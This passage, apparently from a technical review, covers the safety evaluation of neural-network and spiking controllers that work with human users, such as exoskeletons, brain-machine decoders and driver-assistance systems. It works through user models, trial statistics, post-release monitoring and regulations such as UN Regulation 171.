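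The omission may have made little difference to this result, or made it look smaller, since wearers in other experiments saved more energy after practice. The controller's safety is less clear because a wearer who saves energy can still fall, and eight healthy people cannot represent everyone who might use an exoskeleton. Luo and colleagues tested the controller on people, so their success doesn't show that simulation alone would have been enough to certify it.

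### Networks that change their own inputs

A network can fail in a closed loop even without a user, because its own commands can move the plant into states that its training data did not cover. So when a network does worse with a person than it did on recorded data, the person's responses are not necessarily the cause.

A small persistent mistake is enough to start this. Suppose a stable loop leaves a fraction φ of any error from one step to the next. If the network's command is wrong by a constant amount ε, the plant settles at a distance

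ε/(1 − φ)

from where it should be. With φ = 0.9, a mistake of 0.02 shifts the plant by 0.2, ten times as far. An offline test would report only the 0.02. If the network is less accurate at the new position, the shift grows.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, demonstrates the problem in a simulation loosely based on an exoskeleton joint. Without control, the joint's position x changes according to

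next x = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + random noise,

so it drifts away from zero, and faster the further it goes. A conventional controller kept it moving gently within about 0.3 of the centre while Lippi collected 150 samples. A small network with eight hidden units learned from these samples what the conventional controller was failing to correct. Lippi then froze the network, added its output to the controller's and asked the joint to follow a much larger movement.

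In simulations without a user, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. The table compares the average squared tracking error in the other 36.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With the frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With a network that kept learning at a suitable rate | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learned too slowly | 0.7096 |
| With a network that learned too fast, without limits on its updates | 19.3110 |

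When the frozen network did not fail, it reduced the error by about 40 percent, so an engineer who looked only at the successful runs would think it an improvement. A network that kept learning helped far more at the right speed, but did worse than no network if the speed was wrong. An older adaptive method without a neural network had an error of 0.0062, nearly as low as the best network's.

Lippi attributes the failures to the way a deployed network changes the data it receives. The experiment only partly supports this, because the task also changed, from a gentle movement to a large one. At x = 0.3 the cubic term contributes 0.004 per step, less than the typical noise of 0.025, so the training data contained almost no trace of it. At x = 1 it contributes 0.15. Any model trained on the gentle movement would have lacked information about the large one, even if its own commands had not altered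 the data. Lippi also tried a method that removes the bias caused by collecting data while another controller is running. The resulting model still distorted the size of the movement by 48 percent once frozen, which rules out that bias as the main explanation but not the change of task. A cleaner experiment would have kept the movement the same before and after deployment.

Lippi's result, however, shows that a gap between an offline test and actual use is not by itself evidence that the user caused it. An engineer can separate the causes by keeping the task the same and adding one part of the loop at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that an arm exoskeleton's tracking error is 2 degrees on recorded signals, 5 degrees when the network drives the real motors on a dummy arm, and 6 degrees on a person. Three of the 4 extra degrees appear before a user is involved, so a better user model would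 not remove them. If the figures were 2, 2 and 6, the person's body or reactions would be the likely cause, and the engineer could test the body's contribution separately by asking the person to relax.

The best bin width for the decoders changed because people were correcting the cursor, which a recording cannot do. Carroll and colleagues' self-trained cooking agents, however, did badly even with a simulated person who never learned. Unfamiliar behaviour was enough to make them fail, and the real players' learning made the failure less severe.

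## Do spiking networks make the user harder to leave out?

Thill and Riveiro expected the shortcomings of current evaluations to worsen as engineers adopt neuromorphic controllers, because such controllers change "how information is integrated in the system". They describe spiking networks as more biologically realistic than deep networks. One attraction of spiking networks is that they can save energy. Thill and Riveiro cite a 2018 test in which a spiking network on Intel's Loihi chip used significantly less power without losing accuracy.

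If they are right about evaluation, some property of spiking networks should make it harder to replace the user with a script or a bound. The best place to look for that property is the single neuron.

### A neuron with a threshold

The usual model of a spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows

T dV/dt = −V + I,

where I is the input and T sets how slowly the voltage changes. When V reaches 1, the neuron sends a pulse and V returns to 0. The term −V is the leak, which drains the voltage when there is no input. If I is constant and greater than 1, the time from one pulse to the next is

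T ln(I/(I − 1)).

With T at 20 milliseconds, an input of 1.2 produces about 28 pulses a second, and an input of 1.05 produces about 16. With an input of 0.99, the voltage rises towards 0.99 but never reaches 1, so the neuron sends no pulses. If one such neuron turned a wearer's muscle signal into assistance from a motorised brace, the wearer would lose all assistance when the signal fell from 1.05 to 0.99, a drop of about 6 percent.

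Many units in deep networks have a threshold too. A common kind outputs max(0, I − 1), which is also zero at 0.99. But its output fades as the input approaches the threshold. As the input falls from 1.2 to 1.05, this unit loses three-quarters of its output, while the spiking neuron loses only about two-fifths of its pulses. The spiking neuron therefore keeps much more of its output from 1.2 until just above the threshold, and loses it all when the input falls below.

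Engineers avoid this problem by not relying on one neuron. Dethier, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2013), in *Design and validation of a real-time spiking-neural-network decoder for brain-machine interfaces*, spread the thresholds of their neurons at random across the whole range of the signal. Some neurons respond when the signal rises and others when it falls. The decoder recovers the signal x as a weighted sum of the neurons' pulse rates a_i,

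x ≈ φ₁a₁ + φ₂a₂ + … + φₙaₙ,

with the weights φ_i chosen to make the error as small as possible. A slight change in the signal then pushes only a few neurons across their thresholds, and the rest adjust their rates a little.

Filtering removes most of the remaining jerkiness. In Dethier and colleagues' network, each pulse causes a current that decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Filtered this way, the output of one neuron sending 28 pulses a second still swings between 10 and 60 pulses a second. The average output of 100 such neurons, with evenly staggered pulses, stays between 27.7 and 28.2. The filter adds about 20 milliseconds of delay, which would reduce the phase margin by only 3 degrees for the operator in the earlier example, who worked at 3 radians per second.

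Larger networks are also more accurate. On recorded brain signals, the spiking decoder's velocity estimates differed from those of an ordinary decoder by 21 percent of the maximum velocity with 200 neurons, 6 percent with 2,000 and 3 percent with 20,000. So a small change by the user can silence one unit without much effect on the machine if the network is large enough and no single unit has too much influence.

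### Which properties matter for coupling

Four properties could affect how a network interacts with a user.

| Property | Feed-forward deep network | Recurrent network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | None from one input to the next | Kept from step to step | A voltage in every unit, plus whatever circulates through loops of connections |
| Timing | Only the present input counts | Earlier inputs count | Earlier inputs count, and so does the moment each pulse arrives |
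| Thresholds | Often present, but the output changes gradually | Often smooth | A pulse or nothing |
| Learning during use | Possible, though engineers often freeze the network | Possible | Possible |

The 2019 argument cannot depend on internal state in the network, because Thill and Riveiro apply it to deep networks in general, and feed-forward networks have no internal state. With a feed-forward network, the plant and the user supply the state. The argument also cannot depend on spikes, because the neuron in its main demonstration, Froese and colleagues' two-robot model, had a smooth output rather than pulses.

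With a spiking neuron, the part of the demonstration about oscillation would have failed. A smooth neuron with a constant input cannot oscillate alone, so its oscillation with a partner was striking. Given a constant input of 1.2, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron pulses regularly without a partner, because the reset keeps returning its voltage to zero. It still cannot be chaotic alone, because it has the same voltage and input after every reset and so repeats the same cycle.

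A spiking neuron's voltage holds only a brief memory of what the user has done, because the effect of each input fades quickly. With a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, about 8 percent of the effect remains after 50 milliseconds, when a fast reflex might begin. Less than 0.01 percent remains after 200 milliseconds, roughly the fastest that people react to something they see. An early input can also shift the timing of later pulses, but a shift of part of one interval in one neuron hardly matters once the machine averages over many.

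Memory that lasts long enough to interact with a user's decisions has to come from loops of connections or from learning. Dethier and colleagues' decoder uses such loops to carry its velocity estimate forward. Ordinary recurrent networks also have loops, and any network can keep learning while someone uses it.

That leaves two properties specific to spikes, the hard threshold and the exact timing of pulses. Both can make a network's output sensitive to small differences in what the user does. A bound on the user's signal covers all those differences, however finely timed, so it remains valid for spiking networks. But spikes can make it harder to work out what the machine will do for every signal within the bound.

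### Imitating an ordinary controller

For some controllers, using spikes provably makes almost no difference. Petri, Scheres and colleagues (2025) start with a continuous controller that already keeps a plant stable and build a spiking controller to copy it (*Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems*). Two neurons without leak add up the measured signal, one while it is positive and the other while it is negative. When either total reaches a threshold Δ, that neuron sends a pulse of fixed size α and resets its total to zero.

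A simple case shows why the copy works. Suppose the machine is a distance x from its target and the continuous controller moves it back at a speed of 2x. With Δ = 0.01 and α = 0.02, each pulse moves the machine 0.02 towards the target. When x is 1, the total reaches the threshold about 100 times a second, so the pulses move the machine back at a speed of 2. When x is 0.1, there are about 10 pulses a second and the speed is 0.2. The total correction always stays within one pulse of what the continuous controller would have delivered for the same measurements.

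The machine cannot settle exactly on the target, because each pulse moves it by a fixed amount. It hovers within 0.02 of the target. Halving both Δ and α halves this range and leaves the average correction unchanged. Control theorists call this practical stability, meaning that the system ends up close to its target, within a margin the designer can choose.

Petri and colleagues prove this for linear plants with any number of state variables, as long as the plant's equations don't change over time. The earlier *Analysis of a Simple Neuromorphic Controller for Linear Systems* (2024) proved practical stability for plants with only one state variable, using leaky neurons. Neither result includes a user. An engineer could add one by treating the user and plant as a single larger plant, provided the user responds in a fixed, linear way and without delay. A user who learns would change the larger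 plant's equations, so the theorem would not apply.

The result still bears on Thill and Riveiro's claim. If the spiking controller can follow the continuous one as closely as the designer likes, then an engineer who could safely represent the user by a bound with the continuous controller should be able to do the same with the spiking copy, given a little extra margin. If the user and the continuous controller oscillate together, a faithful spiking copy will oscillate with the user too. However, Petri and colleagues chose plants simple enough to analyse, and engineers often train larger spiking networks directly, with no known controller to compare them to.

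### Proving limits on a spiking network

In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) also start from an existing controller, a trained deep network. A program converts it to a spiking network with the same connections. The spiking network runs for several time steps on each input, and its output is the average over those steps. More steps usually bring the output closer to the original network's but take longer.

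The conversion works because each neuron sends pulses of whole-number sizes and carries the remainder forward. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a neuron receives 4.6 at every step. At the first step it sends a pulse of 4 and keeps 0.6. At the second it has 5.2, so it sends 5 and keeps 0.2. Over the first five steps it sends 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5, which average exactly 4.6.

To verify such a network, they write the rule for every neuron at every step as a set of equations and inequalities. With P for the stored remainder, S for the new input and λ for the fraction that does not leak away, the pulse A and the next remainder are

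A = the largest whole number not above max(0, λP + S)
next P = λP + S − A.

They then use a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying such conditions, to look for an input that pushes the network's output outside a chosen range. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the output stays within the range for every permitted input.

Gupta and colleagues took each range from the original deep network, which they assumed to be safe. Of the five controllers they tested, the spiking controller for an inverted pendulum passed with 10 steps, and the one for a double pendulum passed with 6. The single-pendulum controller and both adaptive cruise controllers, which regulate a car's speed, failed at every setting that met the accuracy requirement and fitted the time available.

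The failures show that a low average error does not guarantee that the output stays in range. As the number of steps for the single pendulum rose from 4 to 20, the average squared error fell from 0.041 to 0.001. The output should never have risen above −0.543, but it could reach −0.295 with 4 steps and −0.510 with 20. When the output can leave the range, the original network's safety no longer establishes that the spiking network is safe, although the pendulum would not necessarily fall.

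This analysis represents the environment only as ranges of starting conditions. For the cruise controllers, it fixed two quantities and let four vary, one of them only between 30 and 30.2. The proof covers a single control step, so it does not follow what the car does next, and it does not include the driver. Gupta and colleagues say their next task is to close the loop with the plant.

Checking only the range of a controller's output over one step can miss a basic fault. For example, two controllers might receive an error between −1 and 1, with one correcting by half the error and the other by the same amount in the wrong direction. Both outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, but the first controller halves the error at each step while the second increases it by half. Gupta and colleagues' accuracy requirement would catch a mistake this large, but it averages over sampled inputs, so it doesn't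 guarantee accuracy on rare ones.

Extra steps also add delay, which the range check leaves out. Gupta and colleagues assumed 20 milliseconds per step for the cruise controllers, so five steps take 100 milliseconds. In a machine that someone steers by hand with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, that delay would reduce the phase margin by 17 degrees. So the setting that looks best in the range check could be the worst for the user, as with the long time bins in the brain-signal decoders.

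### The cost of adding a user to the proof

Gupta and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to verify a spiking controller together with its plant, a 2023 paper by Pradhan and colleagues, who represent both as timed automata. These automata move between a limited number of states according to rules and clocks. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to large systems.

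*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in other methods, under the name "state space explosion". If a verifier rounds each neuron's voltage to one of 10 levels, a network of 20 neurons has 10²⁰ possible states. Adding a user model with 1,000 states would multiply that number by 1,000. A tester with limited computing power therefore has a strong reason to leave the user out of a proof about a spiking network, whether or not doing so is safe.

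Contracts may avoid this problem. A contract states that if a network's inputs meet some assumption, its outputs will meet some guarantee. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) applies contracts to neurons that fire probabilistically. An engineer could assume a bound on the user's signals and leave the user model out of the calculation. But the user's signals depend partly on what the machine does, so the engineer would also have to show that the assumption keeps holding while the user reacts to the guaranteed outputs.

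Other recent work concerns robustness, or how much a network's answer changes when its input changes. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that random spiking networks are stable in this sense, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) concerns networks that resist deliberately misleading inputs. However, *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) reports a weakness in timing that average accuracy hides. If spiking controllers share this weakness, replaying a few recordings would be a poor test of them, because a live user's signals would arrive at different moments. A tester could vary the timing of the recordings without a responsive user. None of these forms of robustness determines what happens when a network's answer affects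 its next input.

### An arm that corrects itself

One of the spiking controllers that Thill and Riveiro cite keeps learning while it works. In *A spiking neural model of adaptive arm control* (2016), DeWolf, Stewart and colleagues used about 30,000 spiking neurons, in groups modelled on the brain's motor areas, to move a simulated three-segment arm. They built the controller mainly to explain how the brain controls movement.

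The controller adapts in two ways. First, it can correct a wrong estimate of the arm's shape. It started with an estimate of 3 feet for each segment, but the real lengths were 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 feet. As the arm repeatedly traced an ellipse, its average distance from the target fell from 27 to 6.5 centimetres.

Second, the controller can learn to counter unexpected forces. The researchers applied a force that depended on the hand's velocity, which bent the arm's straight reaches into curves. After less than two full trials, the controller's movements closely resembled the original ones again. In an earlier experiment, people doing the same task needed about 750 trials.

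No user was in the loop. The human results came from other researchers' experiments and served only for comparison. DeWolf and colleagues also prove that both kinds of adaptation are stable, which is valuable for a controller that changes itself. But the correction for unexpected forces is a function of the arm's joint angles and speeds, so it can represent moving through water or mud, which push back the same way each time. A person holding the arm may push at one moment and give way the next with the arm in the same position, depending on what they intend and what they have learned about the arm.

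The controller's fast learning might matter more to a user than its spikes. In the cursor experiments, people and machines settled in different places depending on how fast the machine adapted. A machine that adapts within two trials, paired with a person who needs hundreds, could plausibly show a similar effect. But DeWolf and colleagues took their adaptation rules from conventional robot control and rewrote them for neurons, so a controller without spikes could raise the same problem.

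### Monkeys steering through a spiking decoder

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a safety evaluation of a spiking controller with a human user who adapts to it. The closest experiment is Dethier and colleagues' test of their decoder with two rhesus macaques. They wanted to save power because an implant of the size they considered can give off at most about 10 milliwatts without heating the brain too much, and a neuromorphic chip might decode signals within that limit.

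The decoder was a spiking version of a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a prediction with noisy measurements. It had 2,000 neurons, the most that the researchers' conventional computer could simulate in real time. Electrodes in the motor areas of the monkeys' brains supplied its input. The monkeys had to move a cursor to one of eight targets within 3 seconds and hold it inside a 4-centimetre square for half a second. The researchers switched between the spiking decoder and an ordinary Kalman filter every 200 trials, on at least three days with each monkey.

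| | Spiking decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey L, success rate | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Monkey J, success rate | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Monkey L, average time to target | 1,067 ms | 830 ms |
| Monkey J, average time to target | 871 ms | 708 ms |

Dethier and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for a first demonstration, but monkey L failed about two and a half times as often with the spiking decoder. The cursor first reached the target square about equally quickly with both decoders, but with the spiking one it then tended to wander in and out. Towards the end of the day, the cursor occasionally ended up at the edge of the workspace, and the monkey lost interest until the researchers reset it.

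The comparison on recorded signals had given only the average error, which was 6 percent of the maximum velocity. An error of that size matters little while the cursor is moving fast, but much more when the monkey is trying to hold it still. Dethier and colleagues blame the small number of neurons. The recorded data support this explanation, but the researchers did not test a larger network with the monkeys.

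In a second task, targets appeared at random positions. Both monkeys hit about 40 a minute for more than an hour, until they had drunk enough of the juice reward. The spiking decoder therefore stayed usable over a long session with a live user, although the experiment did not measure anything that could count as harm.

The experiment by Dethier and colleagues provides less evidence about how users adapt. They expected the monkeys to compensate for visible errors, and the monkeys could see the cursor and correct it during each movement. The published averages do not separate these momentary corrections from lasting adaptation. Switching frequently between the decoders makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives a monkey less time to learn how either one behaves. A monkey that had learned to offset the spiking decoder's particular errors should have done worse for a while after each switch,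 so comparing the first and last trials of each block would have helped show whether this happened. The decoder's settings were fixed, so there was no co-adaptation.

Monkeys have also controlled cursors or virtual fingers through other kinds of network. Dethier and colleagues cite a recurrent decoder from 2012, and *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* describes two macaques using a feed-forward network. The tasks and the recorded signals differed, so these results cannot show which kind of network depends most on its user. To find out, researchers would have to give the same users a spiking and a non-spiking controller of equal accuracy and delay, with enough time to learn each. They would then have to check whether tests without the user were less accurate for the spiking controller.

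## How can users be included in a safety evaluation?

When a bound or a script cannot represent the user, an engineer can simulate the user, recruit people for trials, or monitor customers after the machine goes on sale. A simulation can cover millions of situations, but its model of the user is partly a guess. Trials use real people, but usually only a few of them for a short time. Monitoring customers can cover every user for years, but by then the machine may already be hurting people.

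In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) describe a similar trade-off among methods for checking robots that work with people. Generating a controller automatically from a specification provides a guarantee but requires the simplest model of the world. Testing can use the most realistic conditions but guarantees nothing about untested cases. They conclude that engineers have to combine methods.

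### A driver written as a program

Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, checked a simulated driver together with a car's cruise control. They used the example of a convoy in which each vehicle has to keep a safe distance from the one in front. They wrote the vehicle, the route and the driver as parts of one program, which updates all three on each pass through its main loop and checks whether the vehicle is still safe.

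The simulated driver becomes more tired with time at the wheel and on difficult terrain. Fatigue lengthens the driver's reaction time, and a driver who reacts more slowly needs a larger gap. Reaction time also depends on whether the driver gives commands by game pad, speech or both.

Shaikh and Krishnan took these relationships from published experiments, but no experiment showed how to combine them, so they wrote several simple formulas and left the choice open. They then used a bounded model checker, a program that searches every open choice for a fixed number of passes, to look for any combination that broke a safety condition. A "safe" verdict holds for all the formulas they supplied, but the true relationship may not be among them.

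The search found a problem that a test of the cruise control alone would have missed. To keep its distance, the cruise control slowed the vehicle, which made the journey longer and the driver more tired. A more tired driver needed a larger gap, so the vehicle slowed again. After a few rounds, the driver's fatigue passed the acceptable limit. When the route was fixed and the cruise control stayed on, the vehicle kept its distance and fatigue stayed acceptable. When the driver could switch the cruise control off, the search found cases where the driver sped up and came too close to the vehicle in front.

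Each search took less than five seconds on a slow computer. Shaikh and Krishnan thought 100 passes were enough to cover all behaviour, but the model checker could not prove this, so a search that finds no failure rules out failures only within the passes searched. Any failure the checker does find is a real failure of the model.

The main weakness is the model of the driver's behaviour, which Shaikh and Krishnan say they do not validate. They say one can read it as a record of their assumptions about the user. Their fatigue data came from ordinary driving, not from convoys. A user model is also software, so it can have bugs. The printed code for reaction time lacks the statements that separate its cases, so running it as printed would give the fastest setting for both speech and game pad. The reported results differ by type of command, so the program they ran was presumably correct.

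### Learning a simpler driver from a detailed one

Psychologists have built more detailed simulations of people. ACT-R, one of the best known, represents perception, memory and decision-making in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Such a simulation is too complicated for a program to search completely, so Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, propose learning a simpler model from it and using the simpler model to design the automation.

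In their example, an ACT-R driver follows another car on a single-lane road. The driver looks at the time headway h, which is the gap divided by the car's speed, and changes the acceleration by

Δa = k₁Δh + k₂(h − h₀)Δt,

where h₀ is the headway the driver wants and Δt is the time since the last decision. The driver speeds up when the gap is growing or is already larger than wanted, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly. The method then has four steps.

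1. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of headways, rounded to four levels, and records each response.
2. From the responses, it builds a finite-state model, which lists a limited number of driver states and gives the response and the next state for each input. The learned driver had 13 states and, with four possible inputs in each, 52 transitions.
3. A solver treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control. It looks for a strategy that wins whatever the other side does. Here the strategy was to leave the driver alone when the risk was low, prompt the driver to check the headway again when it rose, and brake when it became critical.
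4. The strategy runs with the full ACT-R driver. If it fails, the failure goes back to the learning algorithm and the process repeats.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues found a strategy but did not apply the repeated refinement in the last step, so their example does not show how much the simplified driver leaves out. The learning algorithm compares its model with the full simulation by trying random sequences, so it can miss rare differences. If one sequence in 1,000 reveals a difference, a test of 1,000 random sequences will miss it 37 percent of the time.

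The learned driver model also always gives the same response to the same history. A strategy that wins against this model therefore covers only one very consistent person. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning models that allow several responses, which would come closer to bounding what a driver might do. The safety condition in the example is also weak. It requires only that the following car never passes the position of the car in front, and two real cars in one lane would have to collide before violating it.

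Another difficulty is that the automation's decisions may depend on the driver's mental state. The solver can read this state directly from the model, but a real car has to estimate it from signs such as where the driver is looking.

### Validating the simulated user

Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified a driver model that others had validated. They suggest comparing several simulations of the mind to check whether the learned model is adequate. Agreement among the simulations would show that a result does not depend on one psychological theory, but they could all be wrong about people in the same way. Hajnorouzi and colleagues accept that the method eventually needs testing with real users.

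Evaluators should test a user model on people whose data was not used to build it. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team collect the data for checking a learned component. The same precaution makes sense for a user model, because a model can reproduce its own data well and still fail on other people.

The people studied should also be people who will use the machine. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that engineers can assume that robots of one type behave alike, but that no model of a "typical" human exists. A model of healthy adults is therefore weak evidence about patients. Since operators change their responses to suit the machine, a model fitted to people using last year's version needs to be checked again with people using this year's.

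A user model has to fit more than the average user if the safety verdict depends on unusual ones. Suppose a model and a group of real drivers both have a median reaction time of 1 second, and a car is safe if the driver reacts within 2 seconds. Reaction times often have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal distribution describes reasonably well. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of reaction time is 0.3 in the model and 0.5 among real drivers, 1 percent of simulated drivers are too slow, compared with 8 percent of real drivers, a difference that comparing medians would miss.

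When a model gives probabilities, testers can check them against what people do. The National Academies gives the example of a program that lists the places a pedestrian might go next. If the program assigns the list a 99 percent probability of being right, the list should be right 99 percent of the time. That would mean about 3 misses in 300 predictions, while a program that was right only 97 percent of the time would miss about 9. Testers should make this comparison separately for the situations that matter most, because a model can be right on average but badly wrong in emergencies.

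### From virtual reality to real contact

In trials with people, testers can observe how users respond instead of guessing, but they cannot ethically let a machine hit someone to study the effects. They therefore work in stages. Liu's sequence, for example, starts with virtual reality, then uses a dummy and finally a person.

Testers can use virtual reality to study when people notice a robot arm, where they put their hands and how they react to a fault. They can then use a dummy with force sensors to measure how hard the real arm hits. Next, people can work with the arm at low speed, with an emergency stop, before testers try normal speed. Each stage should have a limit, such as a minimum distance or maximum force, that the machine must meet before testers move on.

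Testers also need to check that one stage predicts the next by measuring the same people in both. Suppose people in virtual reality pull their hands away 0.4 seconds after the robot arm starts moving towards them, but take 0.6 seconds with the real arm. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm travels another 10 centimetres in the extra 0.2 seconds, so a safe distance chosen in virtual reality would be 10 centimetres too short.

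The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers of AI-enabled military systems to combine real equipment with simulation so that they can explore failures safely. It tells them to focus on whether the simulation accurately represents the system and its environment, but does not mention the accuracy of simulated operators at that point. An inaccurately simulated operator could change the result just as much.

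People in staged trials may also act differently when they know that nothing can hurt them, as some of the Volvo drivers suggested. And small, careful steps can miss a sudden change, as they did when the F-14 approached its tanker. Each stage should therefore include the most demanding task that is safe to try, and any simulated fault should come with all the alerts it would cause in use.

Surprise is especially hard to test because a driver who has just seen the automation fail will watch for it to fail again. Each person can be surprised only once or twice, so collecting 300 surprises would take at least 150 people.

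### What a trial without failures shows

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials and nobody is harmed. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 trials, the bound is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

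But trials by the same person are rarely independent, because someone who nearly falls once may have poor balance in every trial. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials by the same person. If 10 people do 30 trials each and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 300 trials are then worth about 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

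More trials with the same people would hardly lower the bound. With 10 people and this correlation, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 50, so the bound stays near 6 percent even if each person does thousands of trials. Recruiting 300 people for one trial each would bring the bound back to 1 percent, provided they are a random sample of the users.

The correction is approximate, and the exact bound depends on how the risk is spread among people. A test with 10 people can mislead. Suppose 26 percent of users fail in a quarter of their trials and the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is 6.5 percent, and the correlation is about 0.2. A random group of 10 has a 5 percent chance of including none of the vulnerable users, and such a group would never fail, however many trials it ran.

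Testers also cannot estimate ρ from failures if the trial had none. They could estimate it from a more common event, such as stumbles, but stumbles may not vary between people in the same way as falls. Reporting the bound for several values of ρ is safer.

User trials alone cannot exclude rare harms. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If each person completed 30 trials, and the results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 6,800 people. If engineers change the design after a failure, testers have to start the count again because the earlier trials tested a different design.

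Engineers can include users by measuring separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how users cope with it. Suppose bench tests show that an exoskeleton's motor cuts out once in 10,000 hours. Testers then cut the motor deliberately while wearers walk in a safety harness, and find that at most 7 percent of these cutouts would cause a fall. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of at most 7 falls per million hours from this cause.

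This calculation is only valid if the deliberate faults resemble the real ones. If the motor cuts out mostly on stairs, where people are also more likely to fall, an estimate made on a level floor is too low. The calculation also covers only the dangerous situations the engineers thought of, so it cannot replace observation after release.

### Watching users after release

A manufacturer with many customers can collect evidence much faster than a laboratory. If 10,000 people use a machine for an hour a day, they reach 3 million hours in 300 days. If nobody is harmed in that time, and the hours count as independent, the harm rate is below about 1 per million hours. But if the machine is dangerous, customers get hurt while the manufacturer collects the evidence.

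The National Academies recommends an "outer loop" for learned components that operate in settings nobody can fully describe in advance. The manufacturer looks for situations that are new to the component, collects data on them, and extends the system to handle them. The chapter on system engineering mostly discusses new objects and conditions, but users also create new situations when they discover a trick or become less careful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of operators who leave less room around obstacles as they get used to a machine. They want programs that can detect such changes while the machine is running.

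To find out whether experience makes users safer, a manufacturer needs to record how long people used the machine, under what conditions, and how experienced they were, both for each incident and for ordinary use. A single rate for all users can mislead. Suppose new users have 2 incidents per million kilometres and experienced users have 4. If each group covers half the distance, the overall rate is 3. If a sales campaign then raises new users' share of the distance to 80 percent, the overall rate falls to 2.4. The manufacturer would report a 20 percent improvement even though neither group had become safer.

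A safety evaluation can track changes in users by following the same people over time, including those who stop using the machine. If cautious users stop after a frightening incident, the remaining group will look more confident than the original one, even if no individual has changed.

Monitoring can also detect a broken assumption before anyone is hurt. If a safety proof assumes that users never push a robot arm with more than 50 newtons, the arm can record every harder push. If a car is safe only if its driver responds within 1.8 seconds, the manufacturer can measure response times in less urgent situations. A recorded violation means the original verdict no longer covers all users, though a monitor can record only what its sensors measure.

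An update can also make earlier records less relevant. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include a monitoring plan to identify changes to the design or surroundings that may call for more testing. Its testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. These options are useful for software, but users who have adapted to the new version may need time to readjust to the old one.

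### What official bodies ask for

Official documents increasingly ask manufacturers and testers to consider users, but they differ in the evidence they want.

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, includes in its hazard ratings a judgement about how easily a driver could control the situation. Shaikh and Krishnan therefore slightly overstated the case in 2013 when they wrote that the standard did not explicitly describe the user's role. ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor cannot recognise an object. It also requires manufacturers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver ceasing to supervise a partly automated car, and to address its risks. To do this, manufacturers need to state and justify their assumptions about drivers. A user model or a trial may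 support those assumptions, but the standard does not require a dynamic user model.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets conditions for approving driver control assistance systems, its term for partial automation. The regulation, in force since 22 September 2024, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who is not. Meeting these rules does not require a model of how drivers learn, nor does it guarantee that drivers will keep paying attention once they know what stops the warnings.

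A further revision would strengthen these rules and also allow the car to do more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft includes better monitoring of disengaged drivers, controllability requirements, physical tests, in-service monitoring and mandatory reporting. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by a European road-safety group, criticises the revision because it would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. The revision would also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

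GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Norway's representative welcomed the changes to driver monitoring but feared that the wider permissions would bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The UN working party sent the draft for a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an amendment, so the new rules could not have been in force by early October even if the vote succeeded. The permissions would also change the driver's task, so trials with drivers who hold the wheel and approve each manoeuvre would be poor evidence about drivers who do neither.

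The US Department of Defense comes closest to requiring trials with users. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on the technical system and neglected how it works with its operators. But the department's 2024 manual already requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating the human and machine as a team. Testers must consider whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its normal operating conditions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers would probably need real operators to answer these questions. The manual allows simulation to supplement live tests but does not require a mathematical user model.

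The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, until test methods for it mature. This gap is important because engineers train many robot controllers with reinforcement learning.

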